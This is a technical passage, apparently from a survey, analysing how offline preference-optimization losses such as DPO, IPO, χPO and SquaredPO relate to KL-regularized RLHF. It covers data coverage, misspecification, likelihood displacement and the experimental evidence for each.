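Their Theorem 2 applies to policies that can produce exactly the same responses as the reference, when μ also covers those responses. Among such policies, the RLHF optimum is the unique global minimizer of the AGRO loss, whether the variance is taken over μ or over the policy's own samples. The proof is the same as for the expanded loss above.

They also compared AGRO with the mixed update, a policy gradient with a true KL term, in a tabular experiment, where the policy stores a separate probability for each response. All the data came from the reference policy. AGRO converged to the optimal policy, but the mixed update did not. They measured distance from the optimal policy by KL(π||π_opt), which also determines how far a policy falls short on the RLHF objective, so the mixed update did worse on that objective too.

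The off-policy gradient of AGRO is

−β E_μ[(R − βw − b) ∇log π],

where R is the reward and b, the baseline, is the average of R − βw over μ. On-policy, the baseline only reduces noise. Off-policy, it is necessary, as Tang, Cohen and colleagues warn, but they omit it a few lines later when they split the gradient into a reward term and the gradient of a squared log-ratio. At the optimum R − βw equals some constant V, so without the baseline the gradient still contains V E_μ[∇log π], which is usually not zero. The k2 estimator, which squares w itself, therefore can't replace the variance on off-policy data.

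Subtraction cancels V in a preference pair. With a single response per prompt, V must be estimated separately, for example by training a second function to predict it. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates V from reference samples before training, using 24 per prompt in the main experiments. The regression target for a response then doesn't depend on which model wrote it, although the paper notes that the average loss still depends on the mix of responses. Keeping responses from older versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.87 percentage points, which suggests that this kind of regression can make good use of off-policy data.

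The evidence for AGRO's advantage over a KL penalty is weaker for language models than in the tabular case. Tang, Cohen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, using fixed responses from the reference policy. AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than the KL-regularized policy gradient. But the penalty in the KL-regularized method was a sum of token-level KL divergences along the recorded responses, which is not the KL divergence of whole responses under the policy. When the training data mixed new samples with replayed ones, the two methods did not differ significantly.

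### When the policy cannot represent the solution

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as avoiding reinforcement learning without loss of generality. This holds if the policy can take any form, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so for most reward functions it cannot represent the matching policy exactly.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, in that case, DPO selects from the rewards βw that the policy class can express the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If a perfect fit is possible, the weights don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and which pairs it favors depends on how often each was compared.

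In their example, three responses a₁, a₂ and a₃ have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference has θ = 0. This policy can't raise a₂ relative to a₃ without lowering a₁ relative to a₃. Since a₂ is better than a₁, θ should be negative, and for large β the RLHF optimum is about −0.5/β. The DPO optimum depends on the data, as the following calculations for their example show:

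| Comparisons in the data | βθ at the DPO minimum | Average reward at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all a₁ with a₂ | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| 80% a₁ with a₃, 10% for each other pair | +0.31 | 1.91 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 2, so in the last row DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Most comparisons there favour a₁ over a₃, and the policy can fit them only by making a₂ less likely. The sign of θ changes once a₁ and a₃ are compared about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. More data or a better optimizer wouldn't help, because the table already assumes unlimited labels and exact minimization.

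Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage alone does not guarantee a good result, since DPO moves in the wrong direction even though the reference gives every response probability ⅓. They are right, but independent draws from this reference would compare the three pairs equally often, and DPO then moves in the right direction (second row). With data from the reference and small reward differences, the expanded DPO loss matches the RLHF objective near the reference, so restricting the policy doesn't make their optima differ. The reversal needs both a restricted policy and data whose distribution differs from the reference.

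AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps these numbers in directions that would not change the local RLHF solution. In the example, a₁ and a₂ must receive the same number, while a₃ can have a different one. If the number for a₁ and a₂ is 1.5 higher than that for a₃, then βθ = −0.5 fits all three preferences exactly, and the fit no longer depends on the pair counts.

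AuxDPO also did better than DPO in practice. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's extra variables also make the loss more flexible, so the gain doesn't prove that misspecification caused DPO's weaker result.

Even unlimited capacity does not help when the preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with the triangle-curl. To compute it, they add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, square the sum, and average over random triples. They use the result to bound the loss that a larger network can't remove. The GPO theorem still applies, but the reward that DPO learns is a compromise between inconsistent pairs, and μ determines that compromise.

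### The data distribution inside the win rate

IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model, but its objective contains μ because the win rate measures success against opponents drawn from μ. Suppose A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. If all three are equally common in the data, A has a win rate of 0.567 and B has 0.6. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy then produces B about 1.4 times as often as A because B beats C so often, even though most raters prefer A to B. If C makes up only 10% of the data and A and B 45% each, the optimal policy produces A about 1.8 times as often as B. B is the more likely output only when C makes up more than a quarter of the data.

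Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed data distribution μ avoids this problem. For every μ, there is some set of preferences in which one response beats every other but IPO does not rank it first. They also constructed preferences with a consistent order for which changing μ can put the best response in any position except the last. Choosing μ to suit the preferences can rank the winner first, but developers don't know the preferences before collecting data.

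The order holds for any μ when preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, but μ still affects how far apart the responses' probabilities are. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −4, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. If C makes up 80% of the data, IPO's optimal policy produces A about 1.7 times as often as B. If C makes up 10%, the ratio is about 8. A and B both almost always beat C, so comparisons with C do little to separate them.

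In this example, under the Bradley–Terry model and with full coverage, DPO's optimum is π_ref exp(R/β) for any μ. The win-rate formula from the expansion is therefore misleading for DPO when reward differences are large, because it predicts that the optimum depends on μ. IPO's optimum does depend on μ, as the formula predicts.

If developers collect new pairs from each trained policy, μ also changes between rounds, so each round has its own KL-regularized optimum, and these optima may not converge. Chen and colleagues analysed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With 75% agreement on each pair, a fixed uniform reference policy and all data from the latest policy, their condition implies that IPO keeps oscillating when τ is below about 0.144. They also simulated the updates on 118 cyclic sets of preferences built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Oscillations grew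 when they weakened the regularization, used more on-policy data or let the reference follow the policy. The simulations applied the exact formula to four responses at a time and did not train a language model.

### Stopping before the minimum

Two objectives with the same minimum can lead to different policies if training stops early. For two responses, the difference in win rates is p − ½ for any μ, so the expanded loss has the same optimum whether or not the data are balanced. But if the log-ratios can be adjusted freely and the gradient steps are small, the distance to that optimum shrinks at a rate proportional to μ(y₁)μ(y₂). This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally common and 0.0099 when one makes up 1% of the data, so training on the unbalanced data takes about 25 times as long to cover the same fraction of the distance. In RLHF the corresponding factor is π(y₁)π(y₂), which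 changes as the policy changes.

Language-model training runs seem to stop before reaching the minimum. In the summarization experiments of the GPO paper, Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps and found that, at a given β, the KL divergence still depended on the length of training. Runs with neighbouring values of β covered overlapping ranges of KL divergence, so a developer could reach a chosen distance from the reference by changing either β or the number of steps. A policy at the minimum would stop changing, so the equivalence theorem alone does not describe these checkpoints.

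## Responses the data do not cover

The results about equal optima require data that cover every response the policy can produce. Preference datasets usually contain two responses per prompt, but a language model can produce many more. An offline loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of responses outside the data, so probability can move to them without raising the loss.

### Zero penalty without equality

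Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data compare only the first two.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.495 | 0.05 | −2.29 |
| Second | 0.495 | 0.05 | −2.29 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.90 | +4.50 |

The margin between the first two responses is zero, so the quadratic penalty is also zero and every GPO loss has the same value as before training. The KL divergence is 0.1 × (−2.29) + 0.9 × 4.50 = 3.82, because the policy now produces the third response 90% of the time.

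Tang and colleagues state that a zero penalty implies π(y) = π_ref(y) for every response y that μ can produce. The example contradicts this. Zero margins guarantee only that the policy is a constant multiple of the reference on a set S of responses that the comparisons link, directly or through a chain. The multiple is π(S)/π_ref(S), the ratio of the total probabilities that the two models give to S, and is about 0.1 in the example. The statement therefore also requires that both models give S the same total probability.

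The KL divergence splits into parts that show what the penalty leaves out. Write s = π(S) and s_ref = π_ref(S). Then

KL(π||π_ref) = s log(s/s_ref) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − s_ref)) + s KL_in + (1 − s) KL_out,

where KL_in compares the two models' relative probabilities inside S and KL_out does the same outside it. The quadratic penalty depends only on relative probabilities inside S. It ignores how much probability has left S and where that probability went.

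*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the derivation of DPO. It proves that if the full KL penalty is replaced with a sum over only the responses in the data, the substitution used to derive DPO still gives exactly the DPO loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether the original problem penalized changes on all responses or only on those in the data.

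Even data drawn from the reference can leave out a response that the reference sometimes produces. In the example, 98% of pairs drawn from the reference would not include the third response. A dataset with one pair for this prompt would therefore probably contain no information about that response, even though the data distribution covers it in theory. Any restraint on the third response would have to come from similar prompts, through shared parameters.

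### A bound when the data cover both models

With enough coverage, a small penalty does guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose that neither the policy nor the reference gives any response more than C times its probability under μ. The KL divergence is at most the sum of the divergences in both directions:

KL(π||π_ref) ≤ KL(π||π_ref) + KL(π_ref||π) = E_π[w] − E_ref[w].

Let m be the average of w under μ. Subtracting m from w inside both averages leaves their difference unchanged. The average of |w − m| under the policy is at most the square root of the average of (w − m)², and that average is at most C times the one under μ. The same argument applies to the reference, so

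KL(π||π_ref) ≤ 2√(C Var_μ(w)).

The variance on the right is the quadratic penalty for pairs of independent draws. In the earlier case where training raised a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and the data came from the reference, C is 500 and the variance is 0.048, which gives a bound of 9.8. The true KL divergence is 2.76. In the three-response example, C is infinite because μ never produces the third response, so the bound is uninformative.

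C can be enormous for long texts because a text's probability is a product of token probabilities. If the policy makes each token of a response 10% more likely than μ does, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ after 500. C is also at least exp(KL(π||μ)), since the average of log(π/μ) can't exceed its maximum. A KL divergence of 45 from the data distribution therefore means C is at least 3 × 10¹⁹. The bound is useful only for policies that have stayed close to the data, which is what the penalty should ensure.

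### Infinite divergence and what remains of it

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to separate offline methods from RLHF. It assumes that the data come from the reference policy. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires that no policy under consideration gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. A weaker local condition requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

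DPO can fail without global coverage, even when it has learned the rewards almost perfectly on the responses it has seen. Suppose the reference produces only the first two of three responses, and the rewards implied by the policy are too low by the same small amount, e, for both. Every margin in the data is then exactly right, but the policy gives each of these two responses exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the remainder goes to the third. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. Since the reference never produces that response, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

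IPO fails in the same way. Its loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses and leaves their total free, so a policy can attain the minimum loss and still give the third response any probability below 1. (The ratio printed in the proof, exp(p/β), takes account of only one order of the pair. With both orders it is exp((p − ½)/β), which does not affect the argument.)

Both constructions need a response with a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model's final step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so the model gives every response a positive probability. If response length is limited, global coverage therefore holds for some finite constant, and the KL divergence is finite.

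The KL divergence from the reference can still be very large. For example, the reference might give each token in a 100-token string of near-gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that produces this string 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference would then have a KL divergence of about 69.

An appendix by Song and colleagues gives an example to which the objection does not apply. A response has reference probability 1/n⁴, and the policy's implied reward for it is too high by n, so the average squared error of the implied reward is 1/n². For n = 10, the response has probability 0.0001 and appears in about one pair in 5,000, and the average squared error is 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the excess reward multiplies the response's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so the policy produces almost nothing else. KL(π_ref||π), the divergence they study there, exceeds 90, and KL(π||π_ref), the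 divergence that RLHF penalizes, is about 9.2. As n grows, the average squared error goes to zero while both divergences grow without limit.

These existence results show that a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still be far from the reference, but they don't show that gradient training that starts from the reference finds such a policy.

For RLHF, the same authors prove a limit. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy satisfies

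KL(π||π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

At that optimum, w(y) = r(y)/β − log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference's average reward divided by β, so the KL divergence is at most the gain in average reward over the reference, divided by β. That gain is at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β, which is 20 when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1.

In RLHF, developers can clip the reward model's output for any response, including those outside the data, but DPO's implied reward, βw(y), has no such limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward for unseen responses were unlimited. Their bound applies to the exact optimum of RLHF training, which a real run only approximates.

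### When both responses become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, so both responses can become less likely while the margin grows. This happened in the summarization runs of Agarwal and colleagues.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

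Their smallest experiments used prompts that asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After brief fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | After | Tokens that gained |
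|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | mainly "Yes" |

The results were similar with IPO, so even the constant curvature of the squared loss doesn't prevent displacement.

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

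A one-dimensional example, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, shows how training can raise the probability of the opposite answer. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction. A move of 2 changes the scores by +2, −2 and −4. Initial probabilities of 5% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Never" then become 76%, 24% and 0.4%. The margin has risen from 0 to 2, as intended, but most of the probability has gone to "Yes". At β = 0.1 the scaled margin is only 0.2, so DPO still pushes 90% as strongly as at the start.

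Training leaves the total probability of the pair unregularized, because the quadratic term resists only the growth of the margin. When the two responses are similar, the linear term can even push that total down.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring groups always lowered the preferred responses' log-probabilities more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised them. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

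The most serious case was safety training with DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had generated for unsafe prompts. Refusals were labelled as better than compliance, but for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so a reward model ranked two similar texts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

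The data in this experiment came from the starting model. The quadratic penalty best matches the KL divergence near the reference in this case, but that did not prevent the failure. Training on human-labelled responses from many other models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. How much the two responses in each pair differed seems to have mattered more here than whether they came from the reference.

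Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores also solved the problem. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred responses prevented the drop too, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### When the fall improves the policy

Song and colleagues describe a case where both recorded responses should become less likely. Three responses lie at equal distances along a line, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compare only the two worst. The policy's scores must be linear along this line, so when DPO learns that the second response beats the first, it extends the trend to the third. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the unseen best response a probability of 98.9%, and the probability of the preferred response in the data falls from 33% to 1.1%. The paper prints the two reward weights in reverse order,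 which would make a recorded response the best one, but the example works with weights 1 and 10, in that order.

As in the example with "Never", "No" and "Yes", the policy extends a trend in the data to an answer nobody compared. This helps only if the true preferences continue in the same direction, and the recorded pairs can't show whether they do.

A simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, gave the same result. The data compared only the first 50 responses and left out the best one. DPO and an online RL method both raised the probability of the best response and lowered that of the preferred responses in the data. In a version that treated 500 responses as unrelated and had data on half of them, DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, but the data provided no basis for favoring good unseen responses over bad ones.

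### Adding a KL term from fresh samples

The most direct remedy is to measure the part of the divergence that the offline data miss. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) trains with DPO on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new samples from the current policy. These samples need no labels, so HyPO requires no reward model.

In the summarization experiments, HyPO sampled two responses per prompt and used each one's log-ratio as the baseline for the other's. This amounts to a penalty of ¼ρ² on pairs sampled from the policy, and the average gradient of that penalty is the KL gradient. In the three-response example, ½ρ² averages 4.15 over pairs sampled from the policy and zero over the recorded pairs.

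They trained Pythia models for one epoch on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries, with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The KL divergence fell by 40% at the smaller size and 29% at the larger, and the summaries improved. The added term had a weight of 0.0001. At the experiment's β of 0.05, the expansion implies that DPO already gives the KL divergence a weight of about β²/2 = 0.00125 near the reference policy, if the data are sampled from that policy. The added term was less than a tenth as strong but still made a large difference, which suggests that it acted where the offline penalty was absent or had faded.

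HyPO still left the policy far from the reference, and its win rate stayed below that of full online reinforcement learning. Sampling also lengthened training to four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO. In a second experiment, on general conversation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. That run also penalized response length, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL term alone.

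### Replacing the KL divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak, even if a method enforces it exactly and the reference gives every response some probability. With rewards between 0 and R, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as exp(R/β), or about 22,000 at R = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates one rare response, the policy can end up producing it most of the time.

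One remedy adds the χ²-divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over responses sampled from π_ref. It grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL does. With both penalties, the largest ratio at the optimum is of order 1 + R/β, or 11 when R/β = 10.

The χ²-divergence also has a direct connection to the reliability of a learned reward. Let Δ be the error in a reward difference. Averaging |Δ| over the policy is the same as averaging (π/π_ref)|Δ| over the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

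E_π[|Δ|] ≤ √(1 + 2χ²) √(E_ref[Δ²]),

where χ² is the divergence of the policy from the reference. A small χ²-divergence thus guarantees that rewards accurate on reference data are still fairly accurate on the policy's own responses. A small KL divergence does not.

The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It adds the probability ratio, exp(w), to each log-ratio w and clips the difference between the two responses' sums. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the responses are sampled from the reference policy, χPO's guarantee compares the trained policy with any alternative policy and depends on how well the data cover that alternative. By contrast, guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

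An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. Four responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, and true rewards ½, 1, 0 and 0. The data contain only the first and last responses. The learner must choose between the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the second and third responses. Both give the same rewards to the responses in the data, and the learner picks the swapped one.

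| Policy at β = 0.1 | First response | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of both recorded responses and gives nearly all of it to an unseen response with no value. χPO fits the same wrong reward, but its policy changes less in response. A larger β would also have protected DPO, whose average reward is 0.305 at β = 0.3. Huang and colleagues therefore base their argument on a more elaborate construction, in which no β gives DPO a good balance between following errors and ignoring useful rewards. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO does not provide the missing guarantee for general policy classes.

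However, the direction with zero penalty remains under χPO. In the first example of this section, both recorded responses have the same probability ratio, 0.101, so their χPO terms cancel just as their log-ratios do, and the loss again equals its value before training.

The theory excludes such a policy by limiting the implied reward on every response, including unseen ones. At β = 0.1, the policy's implied reward for the third response exceeds that of the other two by 9.7 under χPO and by 0.68 under DPO. If true rewards differ by at most 1, a limit on implied rewards could rule out the policy for χPO but not for DPO. But the clipping in the training loss applies only to recorded pairs, so in practice the limit on unseen responses has to come from the model.

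Pipano and colleagues looked for divergences that do not favour displacement. Their argument uses a problem that has the same DPO loss but penalizes only the recorded responses. With t = π(y)/π_ref(y), each recorded response contributes π_ref(y) t log t to the penalty, which is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37, not at t = 1. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, lowering every recorded response to 37% of its reference probability reduces the penalty and loses no reward. Every optimal policy then cuts the recorded responses' probabilities by at least 63%.

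The full KL penalty avoids this fall because probabilities sum to one over all responses. The paper shows that a penalty on recorded responses alone can avoid it only if the penalty is a function of t with its minimum at 1 or above. The proposed method, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)². In the loss, this replaces w with w exp(−w), which magnifies the log-ratios of responses that have become less likely.

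They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with each method at β = 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but no method improved much on the starting model, and a model that had hardly changed would also score about 50%. The settings were standard for DPO and were not tuned for SquaredPO.

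The measurements of displacement are more informative. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

Pipano and colleagues attribute this to the magnified log-ratios, which act like a larger β on a response that has fallen. The loss alone can't guarantee a recovery, because if both responses fall by the same factor, their terms still cancel. Pipano and colleagues likewise prove only that their condition is necessary, not sufficient. But with the magnification, a smaller gap between the log-ratios is enough for a low loss. With log-ratios of −3 and −4 and β = 0.01, the scaled margin is 0.01 under DPO and 1.58 under SquaredPO, so SquaredPO has less loss left to reduce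 by widening the gap.

### Collecting new comparisons

Another remedy is to collect new data as the policy changes. Each round of on-policy DPO samples pairs from the latest policy, gets them labelled and trains on them. If training has moved probability to a response outside the earlier data, that response now appears in the comparisons. In the three-response example, 99% of new pairs would contain the third response at least once. Unlike HyPO's samples, these pairs have labels that also show whether the new response is good.

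*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analysed how coverage changes over such rounds. Their policies score each response by a weighted sum of known features, and the target policy is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. They measure coverage by comparing how widely the sampled responses and the target policy's responses vary in each direction of feature space.

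If each batch is large enough, a round of training brings the policy into a smaller region around the target. Every policy in that region covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative and reduces the error further. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. On-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, where C is the initial coverage constant. The paper also proves that any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, though the two results have different constants.

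Initial coverage still matters because the first batch must be large enough to start the improvement. To avoid this dependence, Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that chooses responses spread across the feature directions, and proved that it converges in two rounds. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO also outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

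The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a labeller that follows them and a policy class that contains the target. The Bradley–Terry assumption matters especially when training repeats, because Chen and colleagues found that rounds of on-policy IPO can oscillate instead of converging when preferences are cyclic. In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, one batch from the starting model was enough to halve Llama's refusal rate. A second batch would have contained the harmful answers that had become more likely, but only after the first had already lowered the refusal rate.

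## What has been measured in language models

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested their account of offline regularization by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used T5X models, which process the post with one network and generate the summary with another, and trained them with each of the six losses over a wide range of β. They optimized with Adafactor, which rescales gradients much as Adam does.

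The models were small even for 2024, though the paper gives conflicting sizes. The "Large" model has 700 million parameters in one appendix and 110 million in the next. The first figure is more plausible, because the standard T5 Large has about 770 million. The paper also gives the length of training as both 200,000 and 20,000 steps. The shorter length fits its evaluation schedule, which has a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

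### The quadratic penalty and the KL divergence during training

In the first experiment, Tang and colleagues estimated the quadratic penalty and the KL divergence at intervals during training. With the squared loss and a large β, the penalty stayed low, and it and the KL divergence rose together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and was much less closely related to the KL divergence. The other losses behaved similarly, though the KL divergence varied slightly more under the logistic loss.

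In the region where the penalty and the KL divergence moved together, the penalty ranged from 10^−1.5 to 10^0.5 (0.03 to 3.2) and the KL divergence from 10^−0.5 to 10^1.5 (0.3 to 32). Tang and colleagues describe the variation in the KL divergence as an order of magnitude more drastic, and warn that small changes in the penalty can cause much bigger changes in the KL divergence. This is right in absolute terms, since the KL divergence rose by about 31 and the penalty by about 3, but both grew by a factor of 100. The ranges are consistent with the KL divergence staying at ten times the penalty, in which case a 10% rise in one would go with a 10% rise in the other.

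The ratio of KL divergence to penalty is harder to explain. It should be about one half when the data come from the reference and the policy is close to the reference, but the measured ratio is about twenty times higher. When the penalty is 3.2, the root-mean-square margin is 2.5, yet the policy's own samples have an average log-ratio of about 32. This could happen if the policy had changed mostly on responses outside the data, or if both log-ratios in each pair had moved together, because the penalty measures neither kind of change.

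This comparison is rough, however. The Reddit pairs came from several sources, so the factor of one half need not apply. A KL divergence of 32 is also far too large for any local formula to be reliable. The ranges are the edges of a box drawn on a logarithmic plot, not paired measurements, and the calculation assumes that both estimates refer to whole responses.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found the same separation in a bandit problem with four actions, where they could compute gradients exactly. With data from the reference, the gradients of the penalty and the KL divergence pointed in similar directions at large β. At small β their cosine similarity dropped quickly and could become negative. For the optimal policies in their example, the similarity is about 0.91 at β = 1 and −0.05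 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05 the policy almost always takes the best action, and returning some probability to the second-best action reduces the KL divergence fastest. The penalty instead pushes the second-best action's probability down, because that action's log-ratio is above the average under the reference.

### Testing the curvature ranking

To compare the losses under a fixed definition of quality, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the summarization data, relabelled every pair with it, and used it as the judge. They computed each policy's win rate against a policy trained online with this judge, using 256 prompts from the training set. The win rates therefore measure how often the judge preferred each policy's summaries on posts used in training.

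The curvature ratio κ predicts that, at the same β, the exponential loss regularizes as strongly as the squared loss and the hinge loss regularizes least. The table compares this prediction with the median KL divergence during training at large β. Lower divergence means stronger regularization. The last column gives the β at which each loss reached its best win rate.

| Loss | κ | Measured regularization at large β | Best β |
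|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | strongest | about 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | strongest | about 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0 | middle | about 10 |
| Exponential | 1 | weakest | about 10 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/2 | weakest | about 10 |
| Savage | 1/2 | weakest | about 10 |

Ranking the losses by curvature at zero correctly puts the squared and truncated quadratic losses above the logistic and Savage losses. The ranking is wrong for the exponential loss, whose measured results are similar to those of the logistic loss, and for the hinge loss, which does better than three losses with more curvature.

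The tails of the losses explain the differences in KL divergence better than curvature does. The three losses with the lowest KL divergence have gradients that become zero or reverse once a pair reaches its target, while the gradients of the other three only shrink toward zero. Curvature may still explain the order within the first group. The gradients of the hinge and truncated quadratic losses both become zero at a scaled margin of 1, but the hinge loss pushes even weakly preferred responses all the way to that margin.

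The approximation around the reference fails at large β, even though the policy stays closest to the reference there, because the expansion requires βρ to be small. At β = 10, a margin of 0.32 is already outside the range in which the logistic series converges.

At small β, all six losses produced similar KL divergences. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the penalty and the KL divergence in that regime. The expansion suggests a simpler reason, that the losses are still close to their linear terms. At β = 0.01 and a margin of 20, the slope of the squared loss has fallen by only 20% from its value at zero margin, and that of the logistic loss by 10%. The linear terms of the six losses differ only by a constant factor, which Adafactor largely removes, so the policies would follow nearly the same path whichever loss is used.

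The difference in the best β is less certain than the table suggests. Based on κ alone, the logistic loss should need twice the β of the squared loss, not ten times. The paper also puts the best β for the logistic loss at about 1, the same as for the squared loss, when discussing a different plot of the same experiment. One estimate is based on overall performance across training and the other on the 90th percentile of the checkpoints, so the best β seems to depend on how one summarizes a run.

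All six losses had similar best win rates at similar KL divergences, so in this setting the choice of loss mainly changed which β worked best.

In a final experiment, closer to ordinary practice, the models were trained on the original human labels, and a prompted PaLM-2 model compared their summaries with those of the starting model on 2,000 examples. Almost every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and the policies trained at β = 0.1 were roughly even when compared with one another. The best β no longer differed between the losses and was about ten times lower than before. The labels, the judge and the baseline had all changed, so the experiment does not identify the cause.

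Larger models have shown wider gaps between methods. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) collected published scores for models trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2, ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard, and ratings from 1 to 10 for MT-Bench.

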